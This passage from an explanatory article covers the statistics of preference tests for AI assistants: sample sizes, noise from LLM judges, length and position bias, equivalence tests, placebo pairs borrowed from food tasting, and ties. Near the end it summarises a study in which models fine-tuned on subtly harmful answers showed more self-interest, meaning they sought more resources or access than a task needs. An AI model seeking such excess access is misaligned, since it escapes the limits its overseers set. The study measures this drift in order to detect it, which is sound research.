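Extra judgments on the same prompts reduce only the second term. With 100 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation would be 2.7 percentage points even with unlimited raters, and the developer could not reliably detect a win rate below about 58%. For a fixed number of judgments, it is best to use as many prompts as possible and collect one judgment on each.

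Sometimes a new prompt costs much more than another judgment on an existing one, for example if a doctor has to write it. If a new prompt costs c times as much, the best number of judgments per prompt is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). With c = 4 and ρ = 0.3, that is about three.

Studies of human ratings mostly support adding more prompts before collecting more ratings of each prompt. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues used nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators to simulate repeated studies. They recommend one rating per item, because this covers the most items for the same budget, but warn that the advice depends on whether items or raters vary more. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that for a measure that counts wins, adding items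 is more likely to help than adding ratings per item. For some other measures, as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

A developer can collect one rating per item and still use many raters. With 400 prompts, for example, 200 people can judge two each, which avoids both kinds of clustering. A simple analysis can hide the drawback of using few raters. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for the same rater behaving similarly across items, it needed a larger budget to get significant results. On one set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

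### Noise from the replies and from the judge

Part of the noise comes from the assistants, because a model answers the same question differently each time. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which depends on which questions the developer sampled. Across many tests with right and wrong answers, he found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when comparing two models on the same questions.

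Developers can reduce prediction noise by averaging several answers per question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models tested on separate samples of that size must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different. Testing both models on the same problems lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

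A forced choice compares two replies to the same message, so it already has the benefit of pairing. The developer can still average over several pairs of replies to each message, with raters judging every pair. But a new message also brings new replies, so drawing more replies to the same message makes most sense when messages are scarce. Wang's measurements cover only tests of correctness and do not account for clustering. Whether prediction noise is also the larger part of the noise in preference tests is an open question.

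An LLM judge adds another source of noise, which a larger sample does not reduce. If one judge makes every choice, all the judgments belong to a single cluster. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates the effect on a test that would need 1,051 independent judgments. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.0001 between judgments, the test needs 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1,000.

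In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges score 4,676 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, using five wordings of the instructions. For each combination of judge and wording, he checked how often the usual 95% confidence interval contained the average over all the judges and wordings. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from a single judge and wording.

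In Messing's safety and political ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On the safety test, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance, while the wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the standard error but require nine times as many judgments. Messing's corrected intervals allow for judges and wordings beyond those tested, so they are too wide for a developer who cares only about one fixed panel. But a developer who reports a 51% win rate from 20,000 choices by a single LLM judge usually means that the new version is better, and a slight bias in that judge could produce the whole margin.

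### What underpowered tests produce

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, drew language researchers' attention to low statistical power before chat assistants were common. They surveyed papers from a 2019 conference and found 117 comparisons in which people had rated a new system and a baseline on a scale. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. About a third did not report the number of ratings per item.

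Card and colleagues simulated rating studies to estimate how large a difference between systems they could detect, using realistic amounts of variation between raters and items from several large datasets. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items gave too little power unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. That figure doesn't carry over to forced-choice preference tests, but the method does. The developer assumes a win rate and some variation between raters and prompts, simulates thousands of tests, runs the planned analysis on each, and counts how many give a significant result in the right direction.

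Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In Card and colleagues' example, 65% of a population prefers system B, and a sample of 25 people has only about 30% power. To reach significance, B needs at least 18 of the 25 votes, or 72%, so every significant result in B's favour exaggerates its lead.

With a true win rate of 51% and 400 judgments, the exaggeration is worse. A result needs at least 221 wins, just over 55%, to be significant, so a developer who detects the improvement will overstate its margin over 50% at least fivefold. About one in eight significant results will favour the worse version. If the developer publishes or acts on only the significant results, these errors do not average out.

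Testing several versions makes false alarms more common. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found at least one significant difference among the six pairwise comparisons in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced that to 4%. But with a stricter threshold, each comparison needs more judgments.

### How common small margins are

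Whether this matters in practice depends on how often two systems are nearly tied. Lee examines this using a mathematical argument and votes from several public datasets.

The argument allows the margin to vary from prompt to prompt. Lee measures the evidence in a judgment by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a coin toss, which is about 2δ² for a small margin δ. The sum over all judgments is the test's "KL budget", K. For any test, the false positive rate and the rate of missed effects must add up to at least ½e^(−K). A test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power therefore needs a K of at least 0.69. For a 51% win rate, that requires at least about 3,500 judgments. The ordinary test needs 19,600, so the bound is loose. Lee notes that the theory supports the scaling with 1/δ² but not the exact constant.

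Lee also states the converse, that a large enough budget guarantees detection, but the proof uses a test that requires knowing every prompt's margin in advance, including its direction. Suppose each prompt is equally likely to favour A or B by 60% to 40%, and the developer uses each prompt once without knowing which it favours. The budget grows with every judgment, but the choices look exactly like coin tosses. In the pork experiment, the preferences of the two tasters who favoured different diets cancelled out in the same way.

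Another theorem covers how to divide a fixed number of judgments among types of prompt. If the differences between the systems are spread evenly over the types, judging each type in proportion to how often it occurs is optimal up to a constant factor. If most of the difference comes from a few types, it can help to screen all types briefly and then concentrate on the informative ones. When Lee replayed existing votes, screening did not help on Chatbot Arena, but it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of curated questions. The win rate on prompts selected by screening is not the win rate on all prompts.

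Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes that named a winner. Six of the pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 judgments to detect at 90% power. With only 34 pairs, the true share of pairs this close could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%. In a dataset of votes on computer code, 27 of 66 pairs were that close, as were 14.2% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images, but many of the margins in both datasets rest on few votes. The minimum for inclusion was ten votes, which is enough to estimate a win rate only to within about 30 percentage points either way.

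Lee concludes that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than people usually collect. The Arena figures do not show that this is true of most comparisons. The median margin there is 0.321, a win rate of 82%, and 26 judgments are enough to detect it. But those pairs include models of very different ability, so a developer comparing two versions of one assistant should expect a near tie.

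Lee also argues that curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench produce larger margins than open voting. His own summary of the margins points the other way, if anywhere:

| Margin | Chatbot Arena (34 pairs) | MT-Bench (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 0.187 |
| Median | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Share of pairs at 0.10 or below | 17.6% | 20.0% |

The confidence intervals for these percentiles overlap widely, so the data do not show that either source has larger margins. In a separate comparison with 100 judgments per pair, MT-Bench had a higher median test statistic than Arena (9.3 against 6.1). That comparison seems to include about three times as many Arena pairs, so the choice of models may explain the difference.

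Lee suggests this is because preferences vary 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. But almost every Arena prompt has just one vote for a given pair of models, so its win rate can only be 0% or 100%, and the variance between prompts includes all the noise of single votes. MT-Bench has several votes per question, and averaging them removes some of that noise. Lee also checked that clustering by prompt makes no difference on Arena, but this shows little because there were hardly any clusters. Prompts do affect how many judgments a test needs, but these data are weak evidence that curation helps.

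Lee recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting the observed margin into the formula. In his example, a 56% win rate in 50 judgments implies a sample of 731. But the 95% interval around that pilot result runs from about 42% to 70%. The test would need only 66 judgments if the true win rate were 70%, and no sample size would be enough if it were 50%. It is safer to choose the smallest margin that would change the developer's decision and size the test to detect it.

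### Showing that a difference is small

A test sized this way may still find no significant difference. To conclude that the two versions are about equally good, the developer needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that they differ by a meaningful amount and requires evidence against it.

The developer first sets a bound m, the largest difference from an even split that would not matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests, then checks whether the data rule out both a win rate of 1/2 − m or lower and a win rate of 1/2 + m or higher, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 1/2 − m and 1/2 + m. For the developer's 204 wins in 400, the interval runs from 46.9% to 55.1%. Even with a lenient bound of ±5 points, the upper end is just above the 55% limit, so the test does not show that the versions are equivalent.

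If the true margin is zero, the number of judgments for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)²/(4m²) ≈ 2.14/m².

A bound of ±5 points requires about 860 judgments, ±2 points about 5,350, and ±1 point about 21,400. These figures assume the true margin is zero. If it isn't, more judgments are needed, and the number grows without limit as the margin approaches the bound.

The 1.282 in the formula is easy to get wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84, as in an ordinary power calculation. But when the true difference is zero, the test can fail at either bound, so 0.84 gives only about 60% power. In one example, Singh calculates that it takes 2,730 test questions to show that two compressed versions of a model differ by less than 2 percentage points in accuracy. For 80% power, it takes about 3,780.

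Whether two scores count as equivalent depends on the bound. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used ±10 percentage points and found that all 12 models tested did equally well in both languages within that bound. A more sensitive test on a subset of matched puzzles detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four of the models. Both results can be right, because a real difference can be smaller than the bound. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its bound of 3 points on a 100-point scale on the grounds that 3 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) set a bound of ±0.25 on a five-point scale, which is tighter than the common rule of half a standard deviation would have given.

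A developer who picks the bound after seeing the data can make almost any result look like equivalence. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original and found that none had set a numerical bound in advance.

Singh also recommends reporting how many individual results changed, because opposite changes cancel in an average. The two compressed versions in his example differed by 0.58 points in accuracy, but 17.7% of the questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In a preference test, the developer can collect repeated judgments on some messages and check whether raters consistently prefer the old version on some of them and the new version on others.

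Even a successful equivalence test covers only the kind of reply that raters saw, so a single-turn one gives no assurance about later turns.

A useful report of a null result gives the numbers of judgments, messages and raters, a confidence interval that allows for clustering, the smallest margin the test could reliably detect, and any equivalence test result. If 400 different people each judged one message, the developer could write: "The new version won 204 of 400 comparisons (51%, 95% interval 46% to 56%). The test had 80% power for a true win rate of about 57% or more, and it did not establish equivalence within 5 points. We compared only replies to opening messages."

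## What raters do when there is no difference

The calculations so far assume that a rater who sees no difference is equally likely to pick either option. Researchers can check this assumption by asking raters to compare two identical items. Food researchers have done this with potato chips and fruit juice for more than twenty years, and some AI researchers now do it with language models.

### Identical potato chips

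In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), consumers compared potato chips, orange juices and chocolate chip cookies. Some pairs were two different products, and others were "placebo" pairs of identical samples. Most people claimed to prefer one of the identical samples, even though they could answer "no preference".

On some answer sheets, people rated how much they liked each sample, and two equal scores counted as no preference. This produced slightly fewer false preferences, and a six-point scale produced the fewest. Kim and colleagues attributed that to the scale having fewer categories, which makes two scores more likely to match.

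*Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) measured how common false preferences are in tests with more than 2,000 consumers. With identical potato chips and a single "no preference" option, about 30% of people chose that option and the rest stated a preference. The option's position on the sheet had no significant effect, but offering two or three such options roughly doubled their use. *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019) found a large difference between countries.

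| Study | Identical samples | Share answering "no preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, one such option | Potato chips | about 30% |
| Jeon and colleagues, two or three such options | Potato chips | up to about 60% |
| Hasegawa and colleagues, 96 Americans | Grapefruit juice | 24% |
| Hasegawa and colleagues, 192 Japanese | Grapefruit juice | 9% |

One likely reason raters report a preference between identical items is that the question "which do you prefer?" suggests there is something to prefer. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014) rewrote the instructions and questions to encourage people to report no preference. Researchers sometimes screen out anyone who reports a preference between identical items (a placebo pair), which tends to leave only 20–35% of the sample. With the new instructions, 80–90%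 remained. Most false preferences therefore seem to come from the test situation. Instructions that strong might also discourage people from reporting real preferences, and a placebo pair can't detect that.

### The identicality norm

If 70% of people will prefer one of two identical chips, a company that finds 70% of tasters have a preference between two recipes can't conclude that the recipes differ. It needs to know how many would have a preference if the recipes were identical. In 2012, Ennis and Ennis proposed the term "identicality norm" for the expected share of preferences between identical items in a product category. The norm was about 70% in the main test by Jeon and colleagues, 76% for the Americans who drank grapefruit juice and 91% for the Japanese. A company therefore has to measure the norm on similar people with the same answer sheet.

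Suppose 200 people taste an old and a new recipe. Each recipe gets 87 votes, and 26 people have no preference. If earlier placebo tests produced a 40-20-40 split, as food researchers have often assumed, the expected counts are 80 votes for each recipe and 40 people with no preference. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the three answers, giving 49/80 + 49/80 + 196/40 = 6.1, just above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. A forced choice would have shown only a tie, but here fewer people than expected had no preference, which suggests that some people like the old recipe and others the new one.

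The calculation treats the norm as exact. If the company had measured the norm on only 200 other people, it should compare the two groups as two samples. The statistic then falls to 3.6, which is not significant. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) showed that the test Ennis and Ennis had suggested gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. In the example, treating a norm from 200 people as exact would raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests for comparing real pairs with placebo data and found two that control the error rate at ordinary sample sizes and still have high power.

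Researchers can also use placebo data when estimating the preference itself. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) extends Thurstone's method to use both placebo pairs and pairs of different products, so that a researcher can estimate response bias as well as the strength of preference. This method keeps everyone in the sample, whereas screening greatly reduces the sample and may leave people who are unlike the product's ordinary buyers (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011, *Paired Preference Tests*).

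### Null pairs in a forced choice

Raters in a forced-choice test can't answer "no preference", so every choice between identical items is a false preference, and counting false preferences is pointless. A developer can still learn from null pairs, which here are either two copies of one reply or two replies sampled from the same system.

With the order shuffled, each side of a null pair should win 50% of the time. If the gap is too large to be chance, something is wrong with the shuffling, the labels or the counting. The developer should also count how often the reply shown first wins. If it wins 60% of the time, raters may be choosing by position in 20% of pairs and splitting evenly in the rest. The 20% figure is probably an upper limit for real pairs, because raters have less reason to choose by position when the replies differ clearly. Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear position bias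 in their study of juice drinkers, but they still recommend balancing the order because other studies have found such a bias.

The developer can repeat a null test to measure how much the win rate varies, without having to guess how correlated the raters' judgments are. For 400 independent judgments, the standard deviation of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points. But if four people judge each of 100 pairs, and they tend to agree on which of the two sampled replies is better, it might be 3.4 points. Measuring the standard deviation takes a fair number of repeats, since an estimate from 20 null tests can easily be off by a quarter.

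A null test that compares two copies of the same text would miss this source of noise, because raters have nothing to agree about. If some raters like the new version's style and others dislike it, each rater will tend to favor the same version across pairs in the real test. In a null test with two replies sampled from the same version, both replies have the same style, so the spread of results can still be too small for judging a real comparison.

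### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A larger sample makes up for random errors, such as misreading a reply, but it can make a bias look like a finding. If a judge's preference for long replies gives the wordier of two equally good versions a true win rate of 51%, that rate is 0.4 standard errors above 50% with 400 judgments, but 4 standard errors above it with 40,000.

Shuffling the order of the replies corrects for position bias but not for bias related to length or style, which stay with the reply wherever it appears. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that LLM judges favour long replies and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compare two replies than when they score each one alone. They argue that this happens because a direct comparison makes it easy to decide based on superficial features.

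In a null test, both replies come from the same system and each side is equally likely to be longer, so the win rate does not reveal length bias. The developer has to count how often the longer reply wins. Suppose it wins 65% of null pairs, and the new version writes the longer reply in 80% of real pairs. Length alone would then predict a win rate of 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% for the new version. The longer reply may sometimes deserve to win, so the 65% may not all be bias. Still, a developer who sees a 59% win rate in that situation has little reason to think the retraining did more than make replies longer.

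### How often raters agree

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two raters who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 for coin tossers and 1 for raters who always agree.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets, and had seven people judge 23 pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of good replies chosen to be close.

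| Raters | Pairs | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 LLM judges (Cao and colleagues) | 50,013 from public datasets | 74.0% | about 0.48 |
| Two LLM judges (Yagubyan) | 29 close pairs | 76% | 0.51 |
| Seven people (Cao and colleagues) | 23, nearly all chosen because LLM judges disagreed | 62.1% | about 0.24 |

The two approximate values of κ assume that chance agreement is 50%. The LLM judges had split on 21 of the 23 pairs that people judged, so the table does not show that people agree less than LLM judges do. Yagubyan cites an older survey in which human raters of generated text reached κ values of 0.3 to 0.6 on subjective tasks, about the same as the LLM judges here.

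Raters also disagree with themselves. Yagubyan asked each judge about the same pair 50 times, in random order, and measured the share of answers that differed from that judge's most common one. This "flip rate" averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20%. The judges picked winners when asked to compare two replies, even though the scores they gave each reply separately did not differ significantly overall. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average gap was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

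In this data, a judge's majority vote needed 11 repeats to match its 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time. Repeats remove only the judge's random error, so the majority vote keeps any bias. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority in a quarter of the cases Yagubyan tested.

He also reports that GPT-4o-mini favours the first reply, but his evidence is weak: "A" won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. The order of the replies changed at random over the 50 repeats, so if "A" is a particular reply, it may only have won because it was often better. If "A" is whichever reply came first, the low flip rates would mean that both judges chose almost entirely by position.

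A judge's inconsistency depends partly on its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 replies five times each. The typical standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. A developer can therefore make a judge look very reliable by setting the temperature to 0, without making its choices more accurate.

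People's choices are unstable too. Lam, King and colleagues, in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, had 90 consumers compare two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks using three test methods. Some people chose consistently within one method but contradicted that choice in another. But the saltier chips and the sweeter drink won overall under every method, so the group's result was more stable than individuals' choices.

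### When disagreement is a difference in taste

A win rate near 50% can mean that raters are guessing or that they have firm preferences that cancel out. Agreement figures don't distinguish the two cases, because two raters picked at random agree about half the time in both. The developer can tell them apart by asking each rater to compare the same two replies again. Raters with firm preferences will nearly always choose the same reply, while only about half of the guessers will.

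Food researchers also use this method. The market-research magazine Quirk's describes a set of 119 tests in which removing people who contradicted themselves revealed 13 more significant differences. It also reports that the share of respondents who cannot tell the products apart is often 60–80%. The method does not remove everyone who guesses, because half of them repeat their choice by luck. It works less well with written replies if people remember their first answer. An LLM judge has no such memory, but at temperature 0 it may repeat an arbitrary choice every time.

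Cao and colleagues studied why LLM judges disagree. Besides asking which reply was better, they asked the judges to compare the replies on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which reply had more of an attribute. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about home workouts. All 19 found one reply more specific, and all 18 who answered consistently found the other more insightful, so they seem to have disagreed about which quality mattered more.

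The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The correlation between different judges averaged about 0.61. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The disagreement was not only random error, because estimates from two halves of a judge's data matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99.

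Taste is only part of the explanation, however. The 85.9% leaves out comparisons where either judge changed its answer when the replies swapped places, so it covers the clearer cases. Agreement was also much lower on attributes that are matters of fact. Judges who chose different winners agreed on which reply was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and some of them must have been wrong.

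Which model wins can depend on the type of user judging. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, had LLM judges compare models' answers to coding problems from the point of view of four imaginary users. On the original problems, GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-4o was 9% for a beginner, 16% for an intermediate programmer, 63% for a researcher and 88% for an advanced user. If each type made up a quarter of the raters, the overall win rate would be 44%, at least 19 percentage points from the rate for any one type. An LLM judge may exaggerate how a beginner thinks, so the spread among real users could be smaller.

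The earlier method of estimating a rater's accuracy from how often two raters agree assumes that one reply in each pair is really better, and that when two raters disagree, at least one is mistaken. If raters want different things, there is no single correct choice, and training them to agree would erase information that the developer needs. Reporting win rates separately for each kind of user would be more useful.

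### Null tests and known doses

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) uses null pairs in testing whether techniques that make a language model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. For each of 220 prompts, Kaplan sampled two answers from the unmodified model and had an LLM judge score each one separately from 1 to 7. Both answers come from the same distribution, so the expected difference between their scores is zero even if the judge is biased. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

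A second null condition tested the software for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the text and the full model accepts or rejects each piece. In exact arithmetic, the acceptance rule leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, so any real difference in quality points to a bug. This check caught two bugs during development.

In October, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the method to changes in how a model behaves. Kaplan asked two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, questions meant to reveal dispositions such as self-interest, defined as seeking more resources or access than a task requires. The self-interest set had 30 questions, each in six wordings. Another language model classified the answers as aligned or not, and the outcome was the share that were aligned.

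For the null test, all 40 versions and settings of the models answered every question twice. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rounds excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful, and compared each resulting model with a version trained only on correct answers. Qwen can write out its reasoning before answering, so he tested it with reasoning switched on and off. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest.

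| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's share of aligned answers was 30 points lower after training on 75% harmful answers.

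He also measured where the noise came from by having the scorer classify the same answers again. The scorer accounted for 2–16% of the variability in a comparison, and the models' own randomness for 73–96%. Most of the rest came from real differences that varied from question to question. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than making the scorer more consistent.

That conclusion may not carry over to forced choices. Kaplan's scorer sorted answers into a few fixed categories and gave the same label 98.5% of the time, whereas Yagubyan's judges had to choose between replies of nearly equal quality. Rescoring with the same model also measures only that model's random error and leaves out differences between judges, which were a large source of variance in Messing's safety test.

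An overall score can hide a change that affects only some dispositions. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions, the model trained entirely on harmful answers gave 2.6 points fewer aligned answers overall, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Its score on self-interest had fallen by about 18 points, but a fall of that size in one of seven equally weighted dimensions lowers the average by less than three points. Kaplan studied self-interest further because it had shown one of the largest shifts. Choosing a dimension for that reason tends to exaggerate the effect, but with new questions the score still fell by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. A single question about which reply is better also combines many qualities, so a preference test can miss a change in the same way.

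### What a clean null test leaves open

Kaplan argues that a scorer's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, so the scorer doesn't need to be more capable than the model it scores. This is true of a scorer that is equally harsh on every answer, but not of one biased towards something the change affects. If retraining makes the replies longer, a scorer that likes long replies will favour the new version, and a null test won't reveal this bias.

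A clean null test also doesn't show that the raters can detect the quality of interest. A judge that tosses a coin would pass every null test. Kaplan's tests of Qwen with reasoning on passed too, but they did not show a 30-point change that appeared when he turned reasoning off. The two assistants with identical first replies, one of which forgets everything after each turn, would produce only null pairs in a single-turn test, so the real comparison would give the same 50% as the null test.

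To check whether a test can detect a difference, the developer needs a positive control, a pair with a known difference. In his September study, Kaplan included two shortcuts that had lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier measurements. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, though they were about twice as large as Kaplan had predicted. He attributes this to sampling the answers differently and to harder problems in the new set.

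To test whether raters check faithfulness across turns, a developer could take the Lisbon conversation, in which the assistant quoted a hotel price of €140, and write two versions of the final budget, one with €140 and one with €110. If raters who have the whole conversation choose the correct budget only half the time, they are not checking it against earlier turns. No null test would reveal this. A single-turn test cannot include this control because the rater never sees the original price.

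## Easy prompts, ties and ceiling effects

A test can miss a real difference if its prompts are too easy, even with careful raters and clean null results. If a user asks two competent assistants for the capital of Portugal, both will answer Lisbon. One may add a sentence about the Tagus, but neither reply can be much better than the other. A rater who has to choose picks more or less at random, and that choice counts as much as any other in the results.

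### What easy prompts cost

Suppose that both versions of an assistant answer a share e of the prompts as well as the prompt allows, and that raters toss a coin on those. On the remaining prompts the new version wins with probability 1/2 + δ₀. Its overall win rate is

p = e × 1/2 + (1 − e)(1/2 + δ₀) = 1/2 + (1 − e)δ₀.

Easy prompts multiply the win rate's margin over 50% by 1 − e, where e is the share of prompts that are easy. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e)², or about 11.1 when 70% of prompts are easy. Suppose a new version wins 60% of the time on harder prompts. A developer who uses only those prompts needs 196 judgments for 80% power. If 70% of the prompts are easy, the overall win rate is 53% and the developer needs about 2,180 judgments.

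If raters can instead call ties, and do so on every easy pair and no other, the developer can drop the ties and test the remaining choices, which have the full margin δ₀. The test still needs 196 of these choices, but they make up only a share 1 − e = 0.3 of all judgments, so the total rises by a factor of 1/(1 − e), or about 3.3, to about 650. In both designs 70% of the judgments carry no information, but in the forced choice they also add noise. Counting each tie as half a win requires the same total. The margin shrinks to 3 points, but the ties add no noise because each scores exactly one half.

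The saving depends on raters calling a tie when they see no difference. Let f be the share of easy pairs on which they pick a side at random instead. Then a share 1 − e + ef of the judgments are not ties, the margin among these is (1 − e)δ₀/(1 − e + ef), and the total sample grows by a factor of (1 − e + ef)/(1 − e)².

| False preferences on easy pairs (f) | Growth in sample when e = 0.7 | Judgments needed in the example |
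|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 times | 650 |
| 30% | 5.7 times | 1,110 |
| 70% | 8.8 times | 1,720 |
| 100%, as in a forced choice | 11.1 times | 2,180 |

About 70% of the people who tasted identical potato chips preferred one of them. If raters of written replies did the same, a tie button would save only about a fifth of the judgments.

False preferences distort the result more when they consistently favor one version. If raters choose the new version on 55% of easy pairs because it writes longer replies, this bias adds 3.5 points to its overall win rate, while the real improvement on harder prompts adds only 3.

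A response's position can also affect whether users choose it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 the site has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. Users can skip the vote, and Arena drops the skips, so every vote it counts has a winner. Arena found that these votes favoured the model on the left and had to correct for it. This bias would appear if some users who saw no difference clicked on the left instead of skipping.

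A developer can identify some ties without asking a rater. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, and in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave the models they compared the same random numbers. Two models then choose the same word whenever they assign the same probabilities to the next word. Two versions of one assistant would therefore give identical replies to some easy messages, and a program could record those as ties.

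On tests with right and wrong answers, this method needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. It requires models with the same vocabulary, and it can change the win rate in a preference test, so the result may differ from what users would choose between independent replies. But for the earlier pair of assistants with identical first replies, every pair of replies would match word for word, so the developer would know before paying raters that opening messages could not separate the two.

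### What a draw means

In chess, a draw counts as evidence that the players are equally strong, so their ratings move closer together. Model leaderboards adopted this rule. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on search assistants and 30,000 on models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

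The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each win, loss or draw from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions under all four rating systems they tried, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference. These relative gains are small. With Bradley–Terry ratings on the search votes, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

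Draws were more common on easy queries and on queries with an objective answer. GPT-4.1 scored the queries in 3,000 of the text votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Queries that scored 0 for difficulty had a risk ratio of 1.37, meaning that a draw was 1.37 times as likely, and those that scored 0 for subjectivity had a risk ratio of 1.35. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no relation to draws. Over all 106,000 text votes, the risk ratio stayed near 1, except among the tenth of pairs with the largest gap, where it fell to between 0.89 and 0.96.

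The evidence on difficulty is weaker than the evidence on ratings. A language model judged how hard the queries were, and no one checked with the people who asked them. Very easy questions are often objective too, so the two ratios may partly reflect the same queries. The effect is also moderate. If 35% of other queries end in a draw, a ratio of 1.37 implies that 48% of very easy ones do. More than half would still produce a winner, though some of those votes may not reflect a real preference.

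The weak link between draws and ratings is harder to reconcile with the chess rule, because under that rule evenly matched models should draw much more often than mismatched ones. A draw is mainly evidence about one message and two replies to it. For example, a hundred draws on questions about capital cities do not show that two assistants are equally good at finding a bug in a program.

Ties still matter to a developer who wants to know how many users will notice a change. Suppose raters call 70% of pairs a tie, choose the new version in 18% and choose the old one in 12%. The new version's win rate is 60% if the developer drops the ties and 53% if the developer counts each tie as half a win. Neither figure shows that raters saw no difference in most pairs, so the developer should report the shares of wins, losses and ties.

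### Choosing harder prompts

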